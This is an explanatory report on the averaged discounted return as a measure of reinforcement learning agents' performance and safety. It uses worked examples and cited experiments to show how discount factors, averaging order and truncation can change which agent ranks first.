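# Averaged discounted return as a measure of the performance and safety of reinforcement learning agents

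## Agents, episodes, rewards and discounting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that rates what just happened, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total it receives over time. Researchers often compare such systems by their averaged discounted return. To calculate it, they add up the numbers a system receives in one run, giving later ones less weight, and take the mean of these totals over many runs. A higher mean is supposed to indicate a better system. If the designer also subtracts points for accidents, the mean is supposed to measure safety too.

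### The agent and its environment

Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, calls whatever makes the decisions the "agent" and everything else the "environment". At each time step, the agent observes the current situation and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new situation and returns a reward, which is a single number and may be negative. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each situation. A policy can specify one action for each situation, or it can give each action a probability of being picked.

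The usual mathematical model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *12.5 Decision Processes*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook, build it from four parts:

- a set of states S, the situations the world can be in;
- a set of actions A;
- the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), the expected reward for that move.

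The Markov condition requires each state to contain everything about the past that bears on the future, so that the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of what happens next. Whether it holds depends more on how the modeller defines the states than on the world being modelled. For example, if a robot's motor fails more often after a long climb because the climb heats it, the state should include the motor's temperature.

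The randomness comes from P. One of Poole and Mackworth's examples is a robot on a ten-by-ten grid. A move takes it in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Bumping into the outer wall gives a reward of −1, and four special squares give rewards of +10, +3, −5 and −10. The same policy can earn very different total rewards on two runs from the same square, so a single run is not enough to score an agent.

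An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. It may end in success, in failure, or at a step limit, which experimenters set so that an agent that gets stuck does not run forever. Some tasks, such as keeping a power grid in balance, have no natural end, so the sum of rewards may grow without limit.

A cost is a number that counts or weighs violations, and it is recorded separately from the reward. A violation is an event, such as a collision, that breaks a stated safety requirement. Some authors also loosely call any negative reward a cost. The stricter sense matters here because constrained decision processes, which limit the average cost, require cost and reward to be recorded separately.

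### The discounted return

An episode produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, where the first step counts as t = 0. The discounted return turns the sequence into one number:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗ rₜ

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. The first reward has weight γ⁰ = 1, and each further step of delay multiplies the weight by γ. For example, an episode of three steps with rewards 0, 0 and 5 has a discounted return of 0.9² × 5 = 4.05 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1 the result is the undiscounted return, which is the sum of the rewards, here 5. At γ = 0 only the first reward counts, so the return is 0.

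(Many textbooks write Rₜ₊₁ for the reward that follows the action at step t. The label differs but the power of γ is the same.)

The discounted return Gₜ from step t onwards satisfies Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, so a program can compute it by working backwards from the last reward, with one multiplication and one addition per step. The same definition works for episodes of different lengths, because a finished episode is equivalent to one that stays forever in a stopping state with reward 0.

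### Why later rewards count for less

The oldest argument for discounting is that it keeps the return finite. Suppose one agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever and another receives 100. Both totals are infinite, so we can't rank the agents by their totals, though the second is clearly doing better. With a discount factor γ less than 1, the weights on the rewards sum to S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. This series satisfies S = 1 + γS, so S = 1/(1−γ), and the discounted return is at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest reward. At γ = 0.99, the two agents have discounted returns of 100 and 10,000.

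Discounting also helps learning algorithms converge. Many of them keep an estimate of the return available from each state and repeatedly replace it with the reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard result that this update, known as the Bellman operator, is a contraction when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. Each full round of updates reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous value, so the estimates converge.

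The average reward, which is the long-run mean per step, also gives a finite value for an endless task, but it can be the same for agents with very different early rewards. In Poole and Mackworth's example, an agent that receives 1,000,000 and then 1 at every step has the same average reward as one that receives 0 and then 1 at every step. The choice of criterion can also change which behaviour is best, as Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) show in *Models of Optimal Behavior* with a small environment that offers three opening actions. The first action is best by total reward over the next five steps (6, 0 and 0), the second by discounted return at γ = 0.9 (16.2, 59.0 and 58.5), and the third by average reward (11 per step).

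None of this gives much reason to discount a task whose episodes always end, because the undiscounted sum is already finite. People often discount such tasks anyway, usually because it makes training work better. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, studied simulated robots in episodes of up to 2,000 steps. They froze partly trained policies and ran each one 20 times from the same starting point. Without discounting, the variance of the return rose steeply as the episodes got longer, but at γ = 0.99 it stayed fairly low. An agent that has to estimate returns from such noisy samples needs more of them, and an unlucky batch can easily mislead it. When Li and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, lower discount factors gave better final results on all three of their tasks, even when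 measured by the undiscounted return.

At least some of this seems to be due to PPO rather than to discounting. The same researchers changed PPO so that it estimates the spread of the return as well as its mean, and this version, trained without discounting, did as well as ordinary discounted PPO or better. In any case, stability is an argument about the training discount, the γ inside the learning algorithm. It does not show that the scoring discount, the γ in the reported result, should have the same value, or that results should be discounted at all. Zhao remarks that the status of γ has become blurred, because the classical view treats it as part of the task, while experimenters now often tune it as a setting.

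The remaining argument for discounting is that rewards may be worth more when they arrive sooner. Zhao's example is a navigation task with a reward of +1 at the goal and nothing before. An agent that maximises the undiscounted return has no incentive to hurry, since it gets 1 whenever it arrives. With discounting, every wasted step lowers the return. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a more extreme example, in which an agent can collect a reward only once, at a step k of its choosing, and receives (k−1)/k. Waiting one more step always makes the reward slightly larger, so with no deadline and no discount the agent waits forever and gets nothing, even though it could have had a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

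The preference for earlier rewards can reflect interest. If money grows at rate i per step, a payment one step away is worth 1/(1+i) of the same payment now, and this ratio is γ. Alternatively, γ can be the probability of surviving each step. If a run has probability 1−γ of ending after each step, the agent is still running at step t with probability γᵗ, and its expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals its discounted return. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus et al., 2019) concludes that learning with a discount amounts to making the policy robust to the corresponding risk of termination.

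Poole and Mackworth list the assumptions under which rewards must be discounted by powers of γ. The main ones are that preferences about the first two periods do not depend on what comes later, and that when two sequences start with the same outcome, removing that outcome and starting the rest now does not change which is preferred. They acknowledge that these are strong assumptions, which fail, for instance, if a second umbrella is worth less to someone who got one yesterday. Humans and animals often discount differently. Fedus and colleagues cite measurements in which the value of a reward declines less steeply at long delays. An advantage of using powers of γ is that the relative weight of two rewards ten steps apart is the same whether they are near or far off, so a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.

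### Effective horizon and half-life

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), expresses the discount factor γ as a number of steps, which makes it easier to see how far ahead rewards matter. It equals the sum of all the discount weights. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, so a reward of 1 per step forever has the same return as 100 undiscounted steps of that reward. Rewards beyond this horizon still count, since a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.37, and rewards from there on carry about 37% of the total weight.

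The half-life is the number of steps h after which the discount weight falls to one half. Solving γʰ = ½ gives h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which is about 69 steps at γ = 0.99. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) defines the half-life for weights on past outcomes, and the same formula applies to future rewards.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Steps until at most 1% of the total weight remains | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
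|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 | practically 0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 90 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 0.00004 |
| 0.9975 | 400 | 277 | 1,840 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 0.37 |

Authors define "effective horizon" differently. This report uses it for 1/(1−γ), which Hutter calls the "quasi-horizon". Hutter uses "effective horizon" for the half-life, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses it for the number of steps after which only a chosen share ε of the weight remains, as in the table's fourth column, where ε = 1%. For γ = 0.99, these definitions give 100, 69 and 459 steps respectively.

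Li and colleagues describe a discount factor of 0.99 as a common choice for simulated robotics, and their own episodes last up to 2,000 steps. A reward on the final step of a 2,000-step episode has a weight of about two billionths, so doubling or losing it would hardly change the discounted return. Whether this matters depends on the task. Hutter observes that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but certainly too little for chess.

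### A delivery robot with two routes

A small example lets the reader check all of this by hand. A robot must deliver a parcel to a customer and can take either of two routes. It earns a reward of 1 on the step that completes the delivery and 0 on every other step.

The short route takes 20 steps, so the robot makes the delivery at t = 19. In 2% of episodes, the robot collides with something on the tenth step (t = 9), and the episode ends without reward. The long route takes 40 steps, so the robot makes the delivery at t = 39, and it never fails. One agent always takes the short route and the other always takes the long one.

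Both deliveries fall well inside the effective horizon of 100 steps for γ = 0.99, so neither reward is discounted to near zero. The collision brings no negative reward and only stops the robot from earning its 1, exactly as a flat battery would. A cost record would list the collision as a violation, but the return does not record it separately.

The survival interpretation of γ does not capture this danger either. At γ = 0.99, it implies a 1% chance of the episode ending after every step, whichever route the robot takes, whereas the actual risk occurs at a single step of one route.

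Researchers still want one number per agent because numbers can be ranked. They can find the best of 50 agents in a table, and a program can pick the best of a thousand training runs without anyone having to judge each one. The number is also close to what the agents were trained to increase. This approach draws on the reward hypothesis, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. Zhao accepts the hypothesis as a foundation but notes that it holds only under certain conditions, and that no reward function of the kind an MDP allows can encourage every behaviour a designer might want.

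Each of the two robots therefore gets a single score, which has to account for both a delay of 20 steps and a crash in one run out of fifty. What can we learn from that score about how well a robot performs and how safe it is?

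## How the averaged discounted return is computed

An agent's score is an estimate of a quantity that nobody can observe directly, the expected discounted return of its policy π:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

The sum runs over the steps of one episode. E is the mean over everything left to chance, including where the episode starts, how the environment responds, and any random choices the policy makes. For the robot that always takes the short route, we can calculate J exactly because we know the probabilities. It delivers at t = 19 in 98% of episodes and gets nothing in the rest, so J = 0.98 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.810. Each episode has a return of either 0.826 or 0, so no single episode has a return equal to J.

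Experimenters usually don't know the odds. They run N episodes instead and take the mean:

Ĵ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ,ₜ

Here rᵢ,ₜ is the reward at step t of episode i. If the episodes are independent and run to their end, Ĵ has no systematic error, and its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

### The procedure

1. Fix the policy. The agent must not learn during the test, or the mean will describe a mixture of policies. If the policy makes random choices, decide whether to keep them.
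2. Draw the starting situations from the range that the score is meant to describe.
3. Run N episodes, each to its end or to a step limit.
4. Discount the rewards within each episode, with t starting again from 0 every time. A program that forgets to reset t will shrink every episode after the first.
5. Average the N discounted returns.
6. Report the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the N returns divided by √N.

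Suppose that traffic now makes the robot's delivery time vary, and that four test episodes at γ = 0.99 turn out as follows.

| Outcome | Steps | Discounted return | Discounted return per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 20 | 0.99¹⁹ = 0.826 | 0.0413 |
| Delivery | 25 | 0.99²⁴ = 0.786 | 0.0314 |
| Delivery | 30 | 0.99²⁹ = 0.747 | 0.0249 |
| Collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The four returns add up to 2.359, so the averaged discounted return is about 0.590. Their standard deviation is 0.394, which gives a standard error of 0.197. An estimate from four episodes is therefore very imprecise, and most of the uncertainty comes from the one collision. With 400 episodes and the same standard deviation, the standard error would be about 0.02. The standard error measures only the effect of random variation between test episodes for one fixed policy, not the variation between training runs.

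Experimenters can remove some of that luck from a comparison by testing every agent under the same random conditions. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, draw up a list of starting states and random disturbances before the test and replay it for each agent. If an episode starts in a bad state, it does so for every agent, and much of the effect cancels when they subtract one agent's result from another's. They compute a confidence interval with a paired bootstrap. They draw episode numbers from the list at random, with repeats allowed, recompute the difference between the agents on those episodes, and do this many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the recomputed differences.

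### Why the order of averaging matters

The averaged discounted return is the total discounted return divided by the number of episodes. Some people also want a per-step figure, perhaps because their episodes differ a lot in length. There are at least two ways to compute one. In the example, dividing the total discounted return by the total number of steps gives 2.359 / 85 ≈ 0.0278. Computing each episode's per-step figure first, as in the last column of the table, and then averaging the four gives about 0.0244.

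The two results differ because they weight the episodes differently. The first calculation weights each episode by its length, so the episode that ended in a collision, with only 10 of the 85 steps, gets 12% of the weight, compared with 25% in the second. Pooling all the steps generally gives less weight to failures that end an episode early.

The choice of calculation can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second robot never collides and always delivers after exactly 30 steps, so its per-step figure is 0.0249 by either calculation. It ranks below the first robot if we divide total return by total steps (0.0249 against 0.0278) and above it if we average the episodes' own per-step figures (0.0249 against 0.0244). Its averaged discounted return is much higher than the first robot's (0.747 against 0.590). Readers can't tell from a phrase like "average discounted reward per step" which calculation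 produced the number, so the author has to specify it.

(There is also a version that averages the returns from every visited step instead of only from the start of each episode.)

*Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots* (Abbas, Mehak and colleagues, 2024) uses a stranger normalisation than these. It trains a robot arm to grasp objects near obstacles, ends an episode when the arm collides with its surroundings, and divides the average return by the average number of steps per *failed* episode. The division is meant to reduce the influence of episodes that collisions cut short. This is a real problem, because the reward subtracts the distance to the object at every step, so an arm that crashes early avoids later deductions. When the average return is negative, the division helps, because a shorter failed episode makes the result more negative. But successful grasps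 earn points, and when the average return is positive, a shorter failed episode raises the score. Our four episodes would score 0.590 / 10 = 0.059, and if the collision had happened at step 5 instead of step 10, the score would double. The score is undefined for an agent that never fails, because it has no failed episodes to average.

The RLinf training library logs a reward figure divided by episode length. Its documentation, *Training Metrics*, describes the result as "hard to read as real performance" and recommends looking at the success rate instead.

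### A long-standing measure in planning

Researchers in planning under partial observation have long scored their programs by average discounted return. These problems are modeled as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent can't see the state of the environment. It receives observations that depend on the state, such as a noisy sensor reading, and must choose each action based on its history of actions and observations.

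Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010), introduced a planner called POMCP that uses the mean discounted return to choose actions. Before each move, POMCP repeatedly draws a possible current state that fits the observations so far and simulates an episode from there. It estimates the value of an action after a given history as the mean discounted return of the simulations that took it. It simulates promising actions more often, adds a bonus for rarely tried ones, and finally plays the action with the highest mean. Silver and Veness also used the mean discounted return to evaluate the planner. They ran it 1,000 times on each problem, or for up to 12 hours of computing, and reported the average total discounted reward.

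*DESPOT* (2016) compares POMCP with a newer planner, also called DESPOT, which plans against a fixed set of sampled scenarios. SARSOP, the third planner in the table below, plans in advance and can't handle the largest problems. In Tag, a robot loses 1 per move while hunting a fleeing target and earns 10 for catching it. In Laser Tag, there are also obstacles, and the robot doesn't know its position. In Rock Sample, a rover earns 10 for sampling a good rock and loses 10 for a bad one. Pocman is a version of Pac-Man with limited senses, and in Bridge Crossing a person feels their way over a bridge in the dark. A dash means the planner ran out of memory.

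| Task | SARSOP | POMCP | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | −6.03 ± 0.12 | −7.14 ± 0.28 | −6.23 ± 0.26 |
| Laser Tag | – | −19.58 ± 0.06 | −8.45 ± 0.26 |
| Rock Sample, 7×7 grid, 8 rocks | 21.47 ± 0.04 | 16.80 ± 0.30 | 20.93 ± 0.30 |
| Rock Sample, 11×11 grid, 11 rocks | 21.56 ± 0.11 | 18.10 ± 0.36 | 21.75 ± 0.30 |
| Rock Sample, 15×15 grid, 15 rocks | – | 12.23 ± 0.32 | 18.64 ± 0.28 |
| Pocman (no discounting) | – | 294.16 ± 4.06 | 317.78 ± 4.20 |
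| Bridge Crossing | −7.40 ± 0.0 | −20.00 ± 0.0 | −7.40 ± 0.0 |

The Bridge Crossing row is easy to check by hand. The best plan is to walk forward ten times, with a reward of −1 for each of the first nine moves and 0 for the last. At γ = 0.95, the discount factor *DESPOT* gives as typical, the discounted return is −(1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁸) = −7.40. POMCP's −20.00 is the penalty for calling a rescue team at the near end of the bridge without crossing.

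The other rows are harder to interpret. In Rock Sample, a good rock is worth 10, but one sampled 20 steps into the episode adds only 10 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 3.6 to the return, so we can't infer from a score of 21 that the agent sampled two good rocks. Silver and Veness scored the game Battleship without discounting, which makes its return easier to interpret. The agent loses 1 per shot and gets 100 for sinking every ship on a board of 100 cells, so its return is the number of shots it saved compared with firing at every cell.

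For Pocman, the 2016 comparison reported the undiscounted return, as Silver and Veness had done, even though they had specified γ = 0.95 for the task. The Pocman column of the original table therefore uses a different measure from the columns beside it. This is stated in the caption, but a reader who copied only the numbers could easily miss it.

The caption doesn't say whether the ± figures are standard errors or confidence intervals. More importantly, they reflect only the variation between episodes under one set-up, not the effect of someone else running the same planner differently. The original table repeats, in parentheses, the scores of 20.71, 20.01 and 15.32 that Silver and Veness had published for POMCP on Rock Sample, where the new runs gave 16.80, 18.10 and 12.23. These gaps are many times larger than the stated errors, and *DESPOT* attributes them to possible differences in experimental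 settings and platforms. On the smallest grid, DESPOT's score of 20.93 is well ahead of POMCP's new score of 16.80 but almost level with the published 20.71.

The same work shows how too few samples can mislead a planner. An adventurer can drive towards a treasure, but each move has a 50% chance of wrecking the vehicle, at a loss of 10, and the best policy is to stay put. The planner had 500 sampled scenarios to divide among the possible readings of a treasure sensor. With two possible readings, it always chose to stay. With 50, each reading had only a handful of scenarios, so the planner often underestimated the danger and drove off in about half of the trials. Its average discounted return was −6.06 ± 0.24. When the researchers added a small penalty for complicated plans, it stayed put and scored 0.

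### Episodes cut off at a step limit

An episode that ends in a delivery or a collision has no further rewards to count. An episode that the experimenter stops at step H may have plenty, and the computed return leaves them out. If no reward is larger than r_max, the missing part is at most

γᴴ r_max + γᴴ⁺¹ r_max + … = γᴴ r_max / (1−γ).

With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, stopping the sum at H = 200 can omit up to about 13.4 of a possible 100, and stopping at H = 1,000 up to about 0.004. If rewards can also be negative, the same formula bounds the size of the error when r_max is the largest absolute reward.

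*DESPOT* happens to include a case where the error is visible. One simple policy for Tag always moves north. It pays 1 at every step and never catches anything, so over an endless run its discounted return is −1/(1−0.95) = −20. The published figure is −19.80 ± 0.00, which is what the sum comes to after 90 steps. The planner itself looks at most 90 steps ahead, because 0.95⁹⁰ is about 0.01, and POMCP uses the same 1% cut-off in its simulations. (It also puts POMCP's −19.58 on Laser Tag in perspective, since this is barely better than wandering about forever.)

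The formula can greatly overestimate the loss from stopping an episode early. If we had stopped the four delivery episodes at H = 25, the third delivery would not have been counted and the score would have dropped from 0.590 to 0.403. The formula allows for a loss of up to 77.8 per episode, which is useless for a robot that can earn at most 1. Because each episode has only one reward to lose, we can lower the limit to 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.778. The actual loss from missing the third delivery would have been 0.747.

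Cutting an episode short makes the score too low if the missing rewards are positive and too high if they are negative. An agent that incurs many deductions late in the episode will therefore look better than it is.

We can correct for this if we know what the remaining steps are worth. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) create environments in which we do, using a method called converse optimality. Researchers normally start with an environment and search for the best policy, which takes too much computation for all but small problems. Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues instead choose the function V\*(s) first, the highest expected discounted return that any policy can achieve from state s, and then work out laws of motion under which it is correct.

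A one-dimensional case of their equations shows the idea. Let s be a robot's distance from a line it should follow and a its steering action, and let the reward at each step be −(s² + a²), so the robot loses points for being off the line and for steering hard. We decide that V\*(s) should be −(2s² + b), where b is a constant due to random disturbances. At γ = 0.99, one law of motion that makes this true is

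next s = 1.227s + a + noise.

The best action is then a = −0.815s. If the noise has variance 0.01, b is 1.98, so the best achievable return from s = 1 is −3.98.

Now test the optimal policy for 200 steps and stop. Its expected score is about −3.71, which seems to beat the best possible policy by almost 7%. It does so only because the test left out the later deductions. Ouerdane and colleagues put them back by adding γᴴ V\*(z), where z is the state in which the episode stopped. They then report the distance from the optimum as a fraction of the optimum:

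gap = ( E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ rᴴ₋₁ + γᴴ V\*(z) ] − V\*(s₀) ) / ( |V\*(s₀)| + ε )

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The gap is 0 for the optimal policy, wherever the cut falls, and negative for worse policies.

This only works where V\* is known, because the experimenter needs its value at any state where an episode might stop. V\* is unknown for ordinary benchmarks. The experimenter could substitute the agent's own estimate of its remaining return, but then an overconfident agent would raise its own score.

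Even with the right V\*, the correction overestimates the return of bad agents, because it is calculated as if the agent acted optimally after the cut. A delivery robot permanently stuck one street away from the customer would still be scored as if it went on to deliver promptly. The overestimate shrinks with γᴴ, so running longer episodes again reduces the error.

The correction probably made little difference to the published results. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose definition of the gap has no added term, tested five learning algorithms on simulated robot arms for 512 steps and on a vehicle for 700. Ouerdane and colleagues include the term in their definition, but their table repeats the earlier figures exactly for all fifteen combinations of algorithm and test. It is unclear whether they recomputed anything. If γ was 0.99, the extra term had a weight of only 0.006 for the arms and 0.0009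 for the vehicle, so repeating the earlier figures may be harmless.

Knowing the optimum makes it possible to measure how far an agent falls short of it, which an ordinary ranking doesn't show. PPO did best on the vehicle, with an average gap of −15.8. Ouerdane and colleagues describe this as near the optimum, but taken at face value, it means that PPO's losses were nearly 17 times the smallest achievable ones. These environments are artificial, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that a strong result on them doesn't guarantee robustness elsewhere.

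### What training software logs

Common software libraries display a number during training that looks like the averaged discounted return but usually isn't. In RLlib, this number is `episode_reward_mean`. A reply in the forum thread *Meaning of episode_reward_mean* explains that it is the undiscounted sum of rewards in an episode (γ = 1.0), averaged over episodes and not over time steps. For the four deliveries above, it would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75, which is also the success rate, while the averaged discounted return at γ = 0.99 is 0.590.

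Stable-Baselines3, another popular library, logs `ep_rew_mean`, which its documentation defines as the mean episodic training reward over the last 100 episodes by default. Neither the name nor the definition refers to a discount. The agent may well be training with a discount of 0.99, so the logged average is not quite what it is learning to increase.

These running averages also break the first rule of the procedure, because the policy isn't fixed. In the forum thread *How rllib train log the reward on tensorboard?*, a user explains that RLlib, too, averages over the last 100 episodes. The average therefore lags behind the current ability of an agent that improved during those episodes, and it can take a while to reflect a sudden drop in performance. Stable-Baselines3 reports a separate `eval/mean_reward` for evaluation episodes, which avoids mixing results from different policies if the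 policy stays fixed while those episodes run.

None of these logged totals can be converted into a discounted return, because an episode's total does not record when each reward arrived. An experimenter who wants the discounted return has to save the reward from every step.

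## How the discount factor changes which agent wins

At γ = 0.99, the delivery robot that takes the short route scores 0.98 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.810, and the one that takes the long route scores 0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.676. Without discounting (γ = 1), they score 0.98 and 1.00. The discount factor therefore changes which robot scores higher, even though neither robot's behaviour changes.

The two routes tie when 0.98γ¹⁹ = γ³⁹. Dividing both sides by γ¹⁹ gives γ²⁰ = 0.98, so γ = 0.98^(1/20) ≈ 0.999. The short route ranks first below this value, and the long route ranks first above it.

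We can also fix γ and calculate how often the short route can crash before it loses its lead. It arrives 20 steps earlier, so it ties with the long route when its success rate equals γ²⁰.

| γ | Short route | Long route | Crash rate at which the short route would tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.132 | 0.016 | 88% |
| 0.95 | 0.370 | 0.135 | 64% |
| 0.99 | 0.810 | 0.676 | 18% |
| 0.9975 | 0.934 | 0.907 | 4.9% |
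| 0.999 | 0.9615 | 0.9617 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0% |

At γ = 0.99, the short route would still rank first if the robot crashed on one in six deliveries. Whoever picks γ therefore also decides how much delay is as bad as a crash, probably without meaning to. Near the value of γ where the routes tie, sampling error also makes it hard to tell which one scores higher. At γ = 0.999, the scores differ by about 0.0002, and an experimenter would need more than half a million test episodes to reduce the standard error of the short route's score to that size.

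### The training discount and the scoring discount

The reversal matters whenever the training discount differs from the scoring discount. If an algorithm trains at 0.99 and works perfectly, its robot will learn to take the short route, but that robot will have a lower undiscounted score than one that takes the long route.

Research on Atari games normally combines a discounted training goal with an undiscounted score. Castro (2025) discusses this practice in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, using the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of about 60 games that has been a benchmark for over a decade. Most agents there train with γ below 1, but researchers report the average undiscounted return per episode. Castro sees some merit in this, since it allows comparisons between algorithms that train at different discounts and the change of objective can act as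 a kind of test, but he thinks it deserves more attention than it gets. The best policy depends on γ, so if the same algorithm runs at two training discounts, we can't tell from theory alone which of the resulting policies is better.

He recommends stating both discounts. The training discount may differ between algorithms, and some algorithms train with several at once, but the scoring discount must be the same for every agent in the comparison. When rewards are positive, a higher scoring discount raises the score of any agent that has to wait for them. If we scored each delivery robot at its own training discount, a long-route robot trained at γ = 0.999 would beat a short-route robot trained at γ = 0.99 by 0.962 to 0.810. If we scored both at γ = 0.99, the short-route robot would win by 0.810 to 0.676.

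### Experiments on the mismatch

Researchers accept the mismatch because training at a high discount factor often goes badly. In *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots whose score was the undiscounted sum of rewards over up to 1,000 steps. The usual training discount of 0.99 has an effective horizon of only 100 steps. To match the 1,000 steps, they raised the discount to 1 − 1/1,000 = 0.999, at which a reward on the last step keeps about 37% of its full weight. This generally made PPO's undiscounted scores worse in experiments with five random seeds.

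They had more success with a correction. Let V_γ(s) be the expected discounted return from state s under the agent's policy. For a higher discount factor γ′, they show that

V_γ′(s₀) = V_γ(s₀) + E[ Σ (γ′ − γ) (γ′)ᵗ⁻¹ V_γ(sₜ) ], summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

so a far-sighted estimate can be assembled from short-sighted estimates at later steps. Take an agent that earns 1 at every step. Going from γ = 0.99 to γ′ = 0.999 adds 0.009 × 1,000 × 100 = 900 to the original 100, which gives the correct total of 1,000. In training, Tang and colleagues used a cheaper approximation that would give 190 here, and they mixed it into the ordinary estimate with a weight of just 0.01. The result would be 100.9. PPO generally did better with this change than without it, but the agent in our example would still be estimating something very close to its return at 0.99.

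*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) examines where the discount enters actor-critic algorithms such as PPO, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates the return. In theory, the critic should estimate discounted returns, and the actor should weight its update from step t by γᵗ. Common implementations discount in the critic but leave the weight out of the actor.

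When Zhang and colleagues scored agents without discounting, they tried discount factors of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1 for the critic. For each setting, they tuned the learning rate separately and averaged 30 runs. The best discount factor was always below 1, and using 1 usually lowered performance.

Li and colleagues, whose experiments appeared in the first section, blamed the noise in long undiscounted returns. Zhang and colleagues found that noise is only part of the cause. They gave the critic additional sampled transitions at each state, which should make its training targets less noisy. With a critic discount of 1, this significantly reduced performance in four of six tasks. They attribute this to long-horizon returns being harder for the network to represent. They also calculated the exact values for a simple chain of 100 states and fitted them with randomly generated features.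 The fitting error grew with γ even without sampling noise, which supports their explanation.

Zhang and colleagues then scored agents by discounted return, where one would expect the theoretically correct algorithm to win. Ordinary PPO beat the correct version in 8 of 12 tasks, each of which combined one of two simulated robots with a discount factor. The researchers suspected that the network still learns something useful about early steps from late ones, which the correct version nearly ignores. To test this, they reversed the sign of every reward after the first step at which γᵗ drops below 0.05 (step 59 at γ = 0.95). Late rewards still barely affected the score, but training on them now misled the network about early steps. The correct version won by a large margin in 10 of the 12 altered tasks. It seems that leaving out the γᵗ weight helps when the end of an episode resembles the beginning,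 and can do a lot of harm when it doesn't.

Li and colleagues tested whether the discount used for scoring changes which of several trained agents comes first, which neither of the other two groups did. In their PointTSP task, a robot has up to 2,000 steps to visit 15 zones. It gets a reward of 1 for each new zone and, once it has visited all of them, a bonus of 0.01 for every step left. TimedTSP adds a deadline to each zone, and missing any deadline ends the episode. In ColourMatch, the robot changes a zone's colour by visiting it and has to make six zones match.

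The comparison had three agents. The first was PPO trained at γ = 0.99. The second was the modified PPO, which also estimates the spread of the return and was trained without discounting. The third, Zone-goals, has a high-level policy, trained without discounting, that picks the next zone and a low-level policy that drives there. Each score below is the mean of 500 episodes, from five trained policies on 100 random maps.

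| Agent | PointTSP, γ = 0.99 | PointTSP, γ = 1 | TimedTSP, γ = 0.99 | TimedTSP, γ = 1 | ColourMatch, γ = 0.99 | ColourMatch, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained at 0.99 | 1.13 | 23.48 | 1.12 | 14.15 | 0.60 | 16.45 |
| Modified PPO, trained at 1 | 0.66 | 23.36 | 0.67 | 16.19 | 0.32 | 16.33 |
| Zone-goals, trained at 1 | 0.81 | 24.24 | 0.91 | 21.95 | 0.93 | 18.95 |

On TimedTSP, discounted PPO drops from first place to last when the scoring discount changes from 0.99 to 1. Li and colleagues traced the agent's paths on one difficult map, where two zones were about to expire. The agent always drove to the nearest zone first, and most of its episodes ended soon afterwards. That failure barely lowers a discounted score, because the rewards from the zones it never reached would have come hundreds of steps later.

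The reversal on PointTSP is less convincing because Zone-goals leads by only 3% on the undiscounted score and the table has no error bars. On ColourMatch, Zone-goals wins at both scoring discounts, so the discount can't be the only reason PPO does worse.

More recent experiments also show that raising the training discount factor does not reliably solve the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trains an agent to adjust the settings of a genetic algorithm while it runs. Larger discount factors helped the agent plan over long runs but made learning less stable. By one summary of the learning curves, the most effective combination was the default discount factor of 0.99 with an adjusted reward function.

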